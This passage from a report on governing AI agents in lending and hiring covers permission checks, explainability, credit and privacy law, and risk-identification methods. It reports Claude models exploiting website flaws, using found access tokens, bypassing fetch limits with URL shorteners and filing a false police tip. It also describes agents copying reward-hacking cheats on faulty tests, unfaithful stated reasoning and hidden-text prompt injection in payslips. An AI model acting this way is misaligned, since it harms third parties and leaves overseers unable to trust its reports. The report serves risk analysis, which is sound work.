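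The check has to run outside the model. The model may misread an instruction such as "never send a refusal before the income check", or text in an applicant's document may override it. A permission check is ordinary code that sits between the agent and the tool, so nothing written in a payslip can change its rules. When the decider agent requests a refusal letter, the code looks up the agent's identity, the case and the result of the income check, then sends the letter or blocks it. Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements lead to the same arrangement, in which the system's architecture enforces limits on an agent's tools.

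A second model can also do some checks, though less predictably than a written rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model's attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier may catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can miss some attempts and stop harmless actions. Enforcing a rule about who may change an interest rate does not require a classifier.

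Approving each action separately leaves a gap, because an agent can combine permitted actions into a forbidden result. FINOS also lists this threat. Suppose the decider agent must stay within the rate table but may correct the length of a loan, and longer loans have higher rates. The agent can then change the applicant's rate by changing the length of the loan. The lender can close this gap by checking the final terms against what the applicant asked for.

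Permissions also tend to accumulate. An engineer might let the retrieval agent edit customer records for a weekend to repair a batch of addresses, then forget to withdraw the permission. Recruiting agents start with wide access because they work across several systems. Nannini and colleagues list the applicant database, calendars, email and the internal HR database among them. Even without an attack, an agent that screens internal candidates could come across their sick leave records in the HR database, and those records could affect its ranking.

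### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. Models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

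The tasks were ordinary. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists web research, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. Most cases fit a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish its task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one case, when an analysis tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited flaws in the site to run the calculation on the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly.

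The best-known case began with a vague task. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. On 18 July it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). If a lender took that long to discover that its agent was sending incorrect letters, the agent would have been sending them for nearly three months.

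Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of these failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. This is encouraging for deployers, who can write better instructions themselves. Anthropic also points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on several layers of defence.

This behaviour differs from what Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The models on the websites were still trying to finish their assigned work. A lender therefore has reason to take overreach seriously even if it doesn't believe its agent has hidden goals, because an agent may exceed its authority just to complete a loan file.

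How relevant the account is to another agent depends on that agent's access. The invented lender's retrieval agent does similar work. It fetches documents from websites and fills in forms, so it will often encounter expired logins and missing pages. The risk agent only reads a file and writes a summary, so it has few obstacles to work around. The account also doesn't show how often workarounds occur in other settings, because Anthropic found most of the cases by searching evaluation records, and it runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. But even rare workarounds matter at a lender's scale. If 1,000 applications a month take 20 tool calls each, one workaround in every 10,000 calls would mean two a month.

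Anthropic's earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, are less relevant. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had not concealed what they did. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. The October cases weaken that reassurance slightly, because they included milder workarounds in ordinary tasks.

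### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a workflow with several agents, agents can copy each other's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by making it return the wrong answer the test expected.

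In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. The results depended heavily on what that record contained.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
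| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after an empty record earlier | 32% |

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may simply use the record as a source of methods that work. The experiments support both. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing a working method mattered too. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. Whether deleting it from the record would do so remains untested.

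Some agents cheated without an example to follow. Among single agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with an empty record. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so when they were not told this. A lender could create the same incentive by telling its agents that any file with every field complete will be accepted automatically. An agent that cannot find an applicant's start date might then make up a plausible one.

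Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. One warning in the team chat cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

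These percentages are not reliable estimates for lenders' and employers' own workflows, because every task was a programming problem that could not be completed honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the company that made a model is not a reliable guide to whether it will cheat.

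The mechanism could still operate in a loan workflow whose agents share a memory of completed cases. Suppose one agent enters an estimated income where the policy requires a verified one, and an automatic check accepts the file because the field is not empty. Later agents that consult the case would see that the shortcut was approved. In hiring, an agent might mark a requirement as "met" without evidence, and other agents might then copy it. Starting each case in a new conversation may help. When Vaid gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared: 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

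### How much narrow tools and fixed limits can prevent

Engineers can fairly reply to much of this evidence that a deployer decides what its agent can reach. An agent without web access cannot submit a police tip or exploit a university's server. Anthropic responded to its own findings by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. A loan workflow needs only a few tools, and the lender can set fixed limits on each, such as the number of letters an agent may send in an hour.

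Existing products support such limits. *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) describes a web-fetching tool that a developer can limit to a set number of uses, five in the example. It also quotes Anthropic's advice to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive, because a model that reads untrusted text alongside private data could leak the data. A loan file is both untrusted and sensitive, because the applicant supplies the documents and they include her bank statements. The agent that reads it should therefore have no open web access, and a separate agent can do any web research without seeing the file.

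The URL shorteners show how a fixed limit can fail. The web-fetching tool restricted the length of addresses, and models got around the restriction by using free public services that shorten them. A short list of approved websites would have been harder to bypass than a limit on address length.

Limiting an agent's tools is much less useful against a bad decision that uses only permitted actions. Vaid's agents had just five tools, which let them list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit their work, and those were enough to cheat. The lender's agent also needs no extra permission to approve a loan because of a manipulated payslip, or to refuse one wrongly, since deciding on loans is its job. The lender could require staff to confirm every refusal, which would protect the applicant with two jobs if the staff opened her payslips. This would not prevent the manipulated approval,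 so the lender would still need to check the stated income against the bank statement.

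## Decisions that cannot be explained or reconstructed

In its letter, the invented lender tells the applicant with two jobs that it refused her because her debts are too high for her income. It doesn't mention that it counted only one of her jobs, so she cannot tell that the reason is based on a mistake.

An explanation identifies the facts and rules that led to an outcome. Reproduction means running the same process on the same case again and getting the same result. Contestation means the person affected can challenge the facts or the outcome and have a mistake corrected.

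A system can be explainable, reproducible or contestable without being the other two. A credit score with a secret formula is reproducible, but a borrower who learns only the number has no explanation and nothing to challenge. If a lender gives every disputed refusal to a member of staff who decides the case from scratch, borrowers can contest refusals, but nobody learns why the agent refused them. Another lender may have a full record of why its agent refused someone, yet accept no appeals and be unable to rerun the agent because the provider has withdrawn the model.

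### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. A lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

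*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, though the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

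The factors a lender must disclose depend on how it made the decision. If a scorecard led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passed the scorecard but failed a person's review, the reasons must come from that review. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. These rules fit an agent poorly, because a language model that reads a file doesn't add up points, and the rule for judgemental decisions refers to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The sensible reading is that the reasons must match what the agent used, but the text is unclear on this.

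The CFPB addressed AI directly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), explaining that lenders could not just tick the closest reason on its sample form if the real one was different. In the circular's example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason for the lender to give.

The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). In its withdrawal notice, the Bureau did not question the content of any of the 67 documents withdrawn, according to *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the consumer law organisation NCLC. Lenders can no longer treat the circular as current guidance, but the wording of Regulation B that it relied on still applies. None of the three changes described in Cooley's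 *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices.

The invented lender's letter probably meets this standard, because the 40% cap triggered the refusal and the lender does not have to show its calculations. But the applicant would receive the same letter if the risk agent had left out her second job because the model treats weekend work as unreliable. The real reason would then be the kind of job she has, and the circular's example suggests that the letter would be too vague.

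The rules on missing information don't help her either. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that if a lender asks for a missing document and the applicant supplies it in time, the lender must evaluate the application again. Her file already contained the payslips for both jobs, so the lender never asked for anything. A sentence such as "We counted income of $2,400 a month from one employer" would let her spot the mistake at once. The law doesn't require such a sentence, but the lender could add one to every letter at almost no cost.

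### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

If the lender asked the risk agent why it left out the second job, the agent would probably give a sensible answer, but that answer may not be the real reason. A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, without looking them up in a log of its calculations. If the lender asks a week later, the model reads the file and the summary and produces a reason consistent with both. Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it reflects what determined the output.

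In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

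Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in hiring. When the models in their tests favoured Black and female candidates, the written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had influenced the decision. An employer that checked only the stated reasons would not have detected the bias.

People also misreport why they decided something, and a loan officer can give a respectable reason for a decision made on a hunch. With a model, though, the lender can test the stated reason by changing one fact and running the case again. Han did this for an applicant whom a simple credit model had refused. In three tests, changing a single fact turned the refusal into a referral to staff, as expected from the stated reasons.

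The invented lender could give its decider agent a corrected summary that lists both jobs. If the agent then approves the loan, the missing income caused the refusal, whatever reason the agent gives. To find out whether the risk agent left out the second job because it was weekend work, the lender could change the payslip to show weekday shifts and have the risk agent summarise the file 20 times with each version. If the second job appears in 19 of the weekday summaries and only 6 of the weekend ones, the model is treating weekend work differently.

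When a fixed rule leads to a refusal, ordinary code can insert the rule and the figures into the letter, so the lender doesn't need a model to write the reason. The figures may still be wrong, but the applicant can see them.

### Han's verifiability gap

Testing a reason in this way requires the model and the records from the time of the decision, and a lender may no longer have them when someone complains. Han calls the shortfall the verifiability gap and defines it as

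G = max(0, ρ − V)

where ρ is the verification that the agent's authority demands and V is the verification that is still possible. The gap is zero if the lender can verify as much as it needs to, and extra records beyond that point do not make it negative. An agent that only fetches credit reports has a low ρ, while one that refuses loans has a high one. Both quantities also depend on who is checking, what standard of evidence applies and how much time has passed. A trace that satisfies a bank examiner may mean nothing to a refused applicant.

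The gap in evidence concerns a single decision, not the whole system. It is separate from fairness and accuracy, because a lender may be unable to verify a fair refusal or may have complete evidence of a biased one.

Han also gives a version in bits, the unit of information:

G = max(0, H(T | Y) − H(B))

H measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for each independent yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. T is the part of the process that matters, Y is the verdict and B is the retained record. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and three such questions remain open: whether the summary included all of the applicant's income, whether it counted a debt twice, and whether it used the latest credit report. The lender needs three bits to answer them. If the retained record answers only the income question, it supplies one bit, and the gap is two bits.

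As Han acknowledges, this version counts stored bits whether or not they are relevant. A lender could reduce the calculated gap to zero by storing three irrelevant bits, such as which servers it used, and still be unable to reconstruct the decision. A gap of zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reconstruction. Han did not calculate a gap for any actual decision, and the studies measured only reproduction, not the quality of explanations. The formula is more useful for thinking about which records to keep than for scoring a lender.

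A lender can reduce the risk of agent decisions that it cannot explain or reconstruct. It can keep better records of why the agent decided as it did, keep what it needs to rerun the process, or give the agent less authority, for example by requiring a person to approve refusals.

### When the model changes after the decision

Keeping good records is largely up to the lender, but rerunning an old decision may depend on the company that provides the model. In Study 1, Han tested this dependence by giving the 32 invented cases from the second study to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. Each release judged each case three times under the same instructions. Han calculated the share of cases in which a release's most common verdict matched that of the first release.

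The share of verdicts that stayed the same was 1.000 for the second release and then fell to 0.906, so three of the 32 verdicts had changed. Every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The cases that changed in the third release were not the same as those that changed in the fourth, so a bank that tracked only the overall share would not know which past decisions to check.

Anthropic had also withdrawn temperature, a setting that helps with replay. It controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and a value of zero comes closest to removing that randomness. When Han requested a temperature of zero on Claude Opus 5, the request failed with a message that the setting was deprecated. Anthropic had never offered customers a random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices.

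Even with these controls, a model that runs on the provider's computers may not reproduce its output exactly. A dated release of Claude Haiku 4.5, set to a temperature of zero, departed from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, which had no such control, did so in 1 of 960. In that run, Opus 5 referred an applicant it otherwise approved and gave a defensible reason, a single past delinquency. Han presents these runs as proof that replay can fail, not as estimates of how often it does. Most loan officers would probably be less consistent than 959 matching verdicts out of 960, so for single calls like these, a change of release looks like the bigger problem.

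Han acknowledges limits to the release test. A new release may include several changes, and its verdicts may be better than the old ones. The test compared releases with different names, so it is not evidence that Anthropic secretly altered a fixed version. Its 32 cases are also too few to estimate how many of a bank's past decisions would change.

Study 3 used no language models or randomness. Han trained an ordinary statistical model on 5,808 real applications for home equity credit, then trained an updated version on 7,745. Both versions used the same five facts about each applicant and the same cutoffs. They approved applicants with an estimated risk below 0.45, refused those at 0.55 or above, and referred the rest to staff. Han tested both versions on another 1,937 applications.

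| | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a bad risk above a good one | 79.01% | 78.99% |
| Estimated risk for applicant 2270 | 0.5580 | 0.5488 |
| Result for applicant 2270 | Refused | Referred to staff |
| Same result when run ten times | Yes | Yes |

The two versions were almost identical by the usual measure of quality, but 23 applicants got a different result. All 23 had been within 0.0161 of a cutoff. Han tried 39 pairs of cutoffs, and at least 14 results changed under each pair, so the choice of cutoffs did not explain the problem. At the same rate, about 12 of the invented lender's 1,000 monthly applications would get a different result.

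Suppose applicant 2270 complains after the update. The lender runs her application again, gets a referral and cannot show why it refused her. An explanation from the updated model would be accurate for that model but would not explain the original decision. The lender can easily prevent this problem by storing the original model, which consists of a few numbers and can be kept indefinitely. With a hosted language model, the lender can run the old version only for as long as the provider offers it.

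### Does a decision have to be replayable?

Han argues that an agent's autonomy is defensible only if the firm can explain and materially reconstruct the agent's decisions. A lender might reply that a complete trace made at the time of the decision is enough. Lenders have been accountable for loan officers' decisions even though nobody can recreate an officer's past state of mind. Compliance with US credit law depends on which factors the lender considered, not on whether it would consider them in the same way again.

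The applicant with two jobs supports this view. The trace would contain both payslips and a summary that mentions only one, so anyone could find the omission and redo the calculation. A replay could even mislead the lender. If the risk agent included the second job this time, staff might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

But a trace cannot show what the model would have done with different facts. If the applicant suspects that the agent would have counted a man's second job, the lender has to run a paired test that changes only the name, ideally on the model that refused her. Her lawyer or a regulator may want this test long after the provider has withdrawn that model.

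Han's definition is compatible with both positions, since the standard of evidence determines whether a decision needs an explanation, a replay or both. In Han's mathematics, a process is reconstructible if someone can recover each step that mattered from the records, and a complete trace makes this possible without running anything. Requiring exact replay for every refusal would rule out most hosted models and do little for applicants like this one. A complete trace is a reasonable minimum for each decision, and the lender can use replay to test for problems that can't be seen in any single file.

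The lender can run such tests before anyone complains. Each month, while the model is still available, it could take 30 refusals, make four versions of each with one fact changed, and run every version ten times. The stored results of these 1,200 runs would remain useful after the model is gone.

### What to keep in the trace

Han recommends keeping the model's settings, the exact data that tools returned, the text of each handoff, the policy thresholds in force and, if the firm runs its own model, the model itself. The table adds to this list and applies it to the invented lender.

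| What to keep | What it could settle for the applicant | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents as received, with dates | Whether she supplied both payslips | A great deal |
| Each tool request and response | Whether the credit report was hers and up to date | A great deal |
| The text of each handoff | Where the second job disappeared | Some |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system refused her, and whether it can run again | None |
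| Policy rules and cutoffs in force | Whether the 40% cap applied that day | None |
| Permission checks and staff actions | Whether anyone opened her file before the letter went out | Mostly about staff |
| The decision, the reasons and the letter | Whether the stated reason matches the rest of the trace | Some |

The program that runs the agent should write the trace, because the agent's own account of what it did is also generated by the model and may be as unfaithful as any other reason it gives. Han models the explanatory value of a record as E = ωφ, where ω is the share of the important steps that the record covers and φ is how faithfully it reflects what happened. If φ is zero, more coverage adds nothing, so a lender could store thousands of pages of unfaithful model-written reasons and still be unable to explain a refusal.

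A complete trace conflicts with privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what a purpose needs (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). An applicant's bank statements may reveal medical bills, church donations and trade union dues. Agents make the problem worse because the model receives the whole text again at each step, so a simple log of a 20-step case could contain nearly 20 copies of each statement.

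The lender can store less data without losing the evidence. It can store each document once and have the log refer to it by a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can also restrict access to the documents and delete them when the period for complaints and legal record-keeping ends. The model versions and cutoffs contain no personal data, so the lender can keep them longer.

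When the lender minimises the data it keeps, it has to decide what is necessary by considering what an applicant would need to challenge the decision, as well as what the decider agent needed to make it. If the lender kept only what the agent used, it would keep the summary and delete the second payslip, which is the only evidence of the mistake.

### When the agent's information is wrong

The payslips in the applicant's file were correct, and the mistake was in the summary. An agent can also gather false information, for example by attaching another person's court record to an applicant with the same name. That applicant is in the best position to notice the error, but only if she can see what the agent found.

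In the EU, the GDPR lets people see their personal data and have it corrected or completed, whoever gathered it. Correcting the data does not automatically reopen the decision, but where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person can contest it and ask for human intervention. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A lender that has run tests with altered facts could give that kind of explanation.

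*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that move personal data between contexts. For example, a recruiting agent might judge a job candidate by a post she wrote for her friends.

In the US, most of these rights come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It lets people see the file that a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, holds on them and dispute errors in it. A lender that refuses credit because of a report from one of these agencies must notify the applicant. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the lender must also notify the applicant if the refusal is based on information from other third parties about her creditworthiness or character. That could include information a loan agent finds on the web.

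An employer needs a candidate's permission to order a report on her from a consumer reporting agency, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. But the notice requirement for information from other third parties covers only credit decisions, not hiring, and federal law does not generally require employers to give reasons for a rejection. A candidate's rights therefore depend heavily on whether the company that assessed her counts as a consumer reporting agency.

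That question is at the centre of *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action that two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed in January 2026. Eightfold sells software that assesses candidates, and its customers include Microsoft and PayPal (Fortune, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists social media profiles among the alleged sources. Applicants also allegedly received labels such as "introvert" before a person had read their applications, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2026). The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is in effect selling consumer reports without letting people see or correct them.

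The case moved from a California state court to federal court, and in April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argued that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, and that the Act does not cover this.

The two sides are partly describing different products. If the software only compares a submitted CV with a job description, Eightfold's argument is strong, because few people would call a CV-sorting program a credit bureau. If it adds information from elsewhere, it looks much more like the businesses Congress had in mind. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) describes a platform that combines CVs with public professional information, employers' data and proprietary data sets. This description favours the plaintiffs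 on the facts, though the court would still have to decide whether a match score is a consumer report.

Even if the plaintiffs win, the scores might not be easy to challenge. A candidate can prove that an employment date is wrong, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a score of 2 should have been a 4. She would need to know which facts had lowered it.

The ruling could also fail to cover many AI agents. The Act regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. An employer that runs its own agent could collect the same facts about a candidate from the open web without buying a report. The Act would then probably not apply, and the candidate would have no right under it to see what the agent had found.

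## Methods for finding the risks of an agent

Risk identification is the step in which an organisation finds and describes possible harms and their causes, before it rates and treats the risks. Anyone who follows the file of the applicant with two jobs from payslips to refusal letter can see where her second income is lost. The lender's task is harder because it needs to find such problems before it refuses anyone, without knowing which file to follow.

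An analyst can check the workflow against a published catalogue of risks, pair each part of the agent with general types of failure, ask how each step of the workflow could fail, or ask when each action would cause harm. These methods overlap, but an analyst who uses only one will probably miss risks that another would reveal.

### Listing what the agents do

All four methods need the same raw material. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin with a full inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, which data and systems it uses, and whose rights are at stake. They propose this inventory for working out which EU laws apply, but it is also a good starting point for a search for risks. For the invented lender it might look like this:

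| Agent | Actions | Data | Connected systems | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Requests documents, orders credit reports, collects files from websites | Payslips, bank statements, credit reports | Email, credit bureau, payroll and bank websites | The applicant; people named in her statements |
| Risk agent | Writes a one-page summary for the decider agent | The whole file | Case database | The applicant |
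| Decider agent | Approves, declines or refers the case; sends the letter | The summary, the lender's policy and rate table | Loan system, letter system | The applicant; anyone who depends on the loan |

The risk agent only passes a page of text to another agent. An inventory limited to external actions would leave its row nearly empty, even though the second income goes missing at this step. The lender should therefore list internal handoffs as well.

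The inventory can be used for a quick check against a "rule of 2" for agents, which Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. An analyst who checks the lender's agents one at a time might clear them all even though the workflow as a whole does all three, because the risk agent reads the untrusted payslips and a different agent sends the refusals.

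Tiering tools use similar facts to determine how much scrutiny an agent needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the highest tier, and a system with several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. In the paper's illustration, a typical decision-support agent averages 1.42 but still reaches the highest tier because some agents of this kind handle regulated data.

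The lender would not learn much about its three agents from the result. All of them handle credit files, so all of them would probably be in the highest tier, from the one that fetches payslips to the one that refuses loans. The tool treats credit decisions only as an additional factor, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier, and none of its twelve dimensions is about discrimination. Two assessors could also disagree about "blast radius", the scale of possible harm. One could score it 1 because each refusal affects one person, and the other could score it 3 because the agent deals with the public. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. The tool is more useful for separating the loan workflow from, say, an agent that answers employees' questions about holidays, so that the lender knows where to spend its time.

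### Checking against catalogues

The quickest way to begin is with a list of what has gone wrong elsewhere. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists ten categories of risk for agents, which it calls the "most critical security risks" (OWASP, 2025). The ten are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of these categories to a real incident or a demonstrated attack.

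For each category, the analyst looks for places in the workflow where it could occur. Goal hijacking, for instance, requires an outsider's text to reach a model. At the lender, such text arrives through payslip files and the websites that the retrieval agent visits, so the analyst writes down two risks. Hidden text in a payslip could raise the income recorded for an applicant, and hidden text on a website could make the retrieval agent send other people's bank statements to a stranger.

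*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines most of these categories in terms of an attacker or a compromised component. Cascading failures are an exception, since an ordinary fault can also start one. In the example given, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting systems down. The missing income follows the same pattern, because the decider agent treats an incomplete summary as complete. But an analyst who reads "cascading failures" still has to think of payslips without help from the list. Discrimination has no category of its own. That's reasonable in a security list, but a lender that relied on the list alone would record very little about wrongful refusals.

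The catalogues from FINOS relate more closely to lending. Its list of 32 threats to multi-agent systems includes discriminatory outputs, with postal codes as an example of a proxy, and outputs without a traceable rationale. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan system that invents a past bankruptcy when summarising an application, which leads to an unfair refusal.

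The framework also mentions omissions under inconsistent behaviour, with the example of a summariser that leaves out critical sections on some runs but not on others. An analyst who followed this entry would have the risk agent summarise the same file several times and compare the results. This test would miss the omission if the agent dropped the second job every time, because the summaries would match.

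Risk catalogues take little effort to use and pool the experience of many organisations. They work best for risks that arise in much the same way everywhere, such as hidden instructions in documents, and worst for mistakes that depend on how a particular lender divides its work.

### Combining elements, failure modes and hazards

The framework by Khoo and colleagues is also abbreviated ARC but is unrelated to TrustX. Analysts can use it to generate risks as well as look them up. Each risk must originate in an element of the system, occur through a failure mode and lead to a hazard, the framework's term for the resulting impact.

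The framework's 20 elements are the four components of an agent (model, instructions, tools and memory), three features of the system's design (architecture, access controls and monitoring) and 13 capabilities, such as sending official communications, making transactions and managing files. With three general failure modes and nine kinds of hazard, there are 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 possible combinations.

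For the lender, the analyst can combine "official communication", "agent failure" and "misrepresentation" to describe a refusal letter that gives the wrong reason. "Tools", "malfunction" and "misrepresentation" might suggest a credit bureau that returns the report of someone with the same name as the applicant. If the analyst replaces "tools" with "agentic architecture" and "malfunction" with "agent failure", the risk becomes that one agent's mistake spreads to the next, which Khoo and colleagues include in their draft list as "cascading errors". This tells the analyst to look at the handoffs between agents, but the analyst still has to work out which facts could be lost there.

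Many of the 540 combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which makes the list manageable. A lender that applied this filter strictly could discard risks specific to its own workflow, such as a one-page limit that leaves no room to mention a second job.

The organisation then rates each risk and sets aside those below its own threshold. In one of the framework's two worked examples, 38 risks apply to a research assistant and 10 remain after rating, which require 17 controls. In the other, 48 risks apply to an agent that builds web apps and 25 remain, partly because its company has set a lower threshold. The final number depends on the company's caution as well as on the agent. Developers without safety training can follow the procedure, which is an advantage, but Khoo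 and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated it empirically.

### Asking how each step could fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method from the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe its steps. The analyst lists what each part of a system or process has to do, then the ways in which it could fail to do so. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect, the cause and the existing means of detection, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

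RPN = S × O × D

S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the cause is likely to occur, and D is how hard the failure is to detect, with 10 the hardest.

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA to the filters that prepare training data for an image generator, looking for filters that did nothing, too little, too much or something unintended. The same four categories work for the risk agent's task of reporting an applicant's income. The agent could report no income, report income from only one of two jobs, count a one-off gift as salary, or report the salary of the person who shares the applicant's bank account. The second failure is the one in the applicant's case, and an analyst could identify it within minutes.

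The detection score is particularly useful for automated refusals. Suppose the lender gives the missing income 6 for severity and 9 for occurrence. It also gives it 9 for detection, because nobody opens the files of people it declined. The priority number is 486. An outage at the credit bureau might get 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and only 1 for detection, since everyone notices when reports stop arriving. Its priority number is 27. The first number is 18 times the second, with a factor of two due to severity and a factor of nine due to detection.

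FMEA depends heavily on how the analyst describes each task. If the risk agent's task is to "report all verified income", omitting a job is a failure. If its task is to "write a one-page summary", a page that omits a job still fulfils the task, so the analyst records no failure. FMEA also examines the parts one by one, so it can miss harm that occurs even when every part works as its designers intended.

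### Asking when an action would cause harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins by identifying what people could lose. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because STPA analysts look for unsafe states of the whole system and do not estimate the likelihood of failures.

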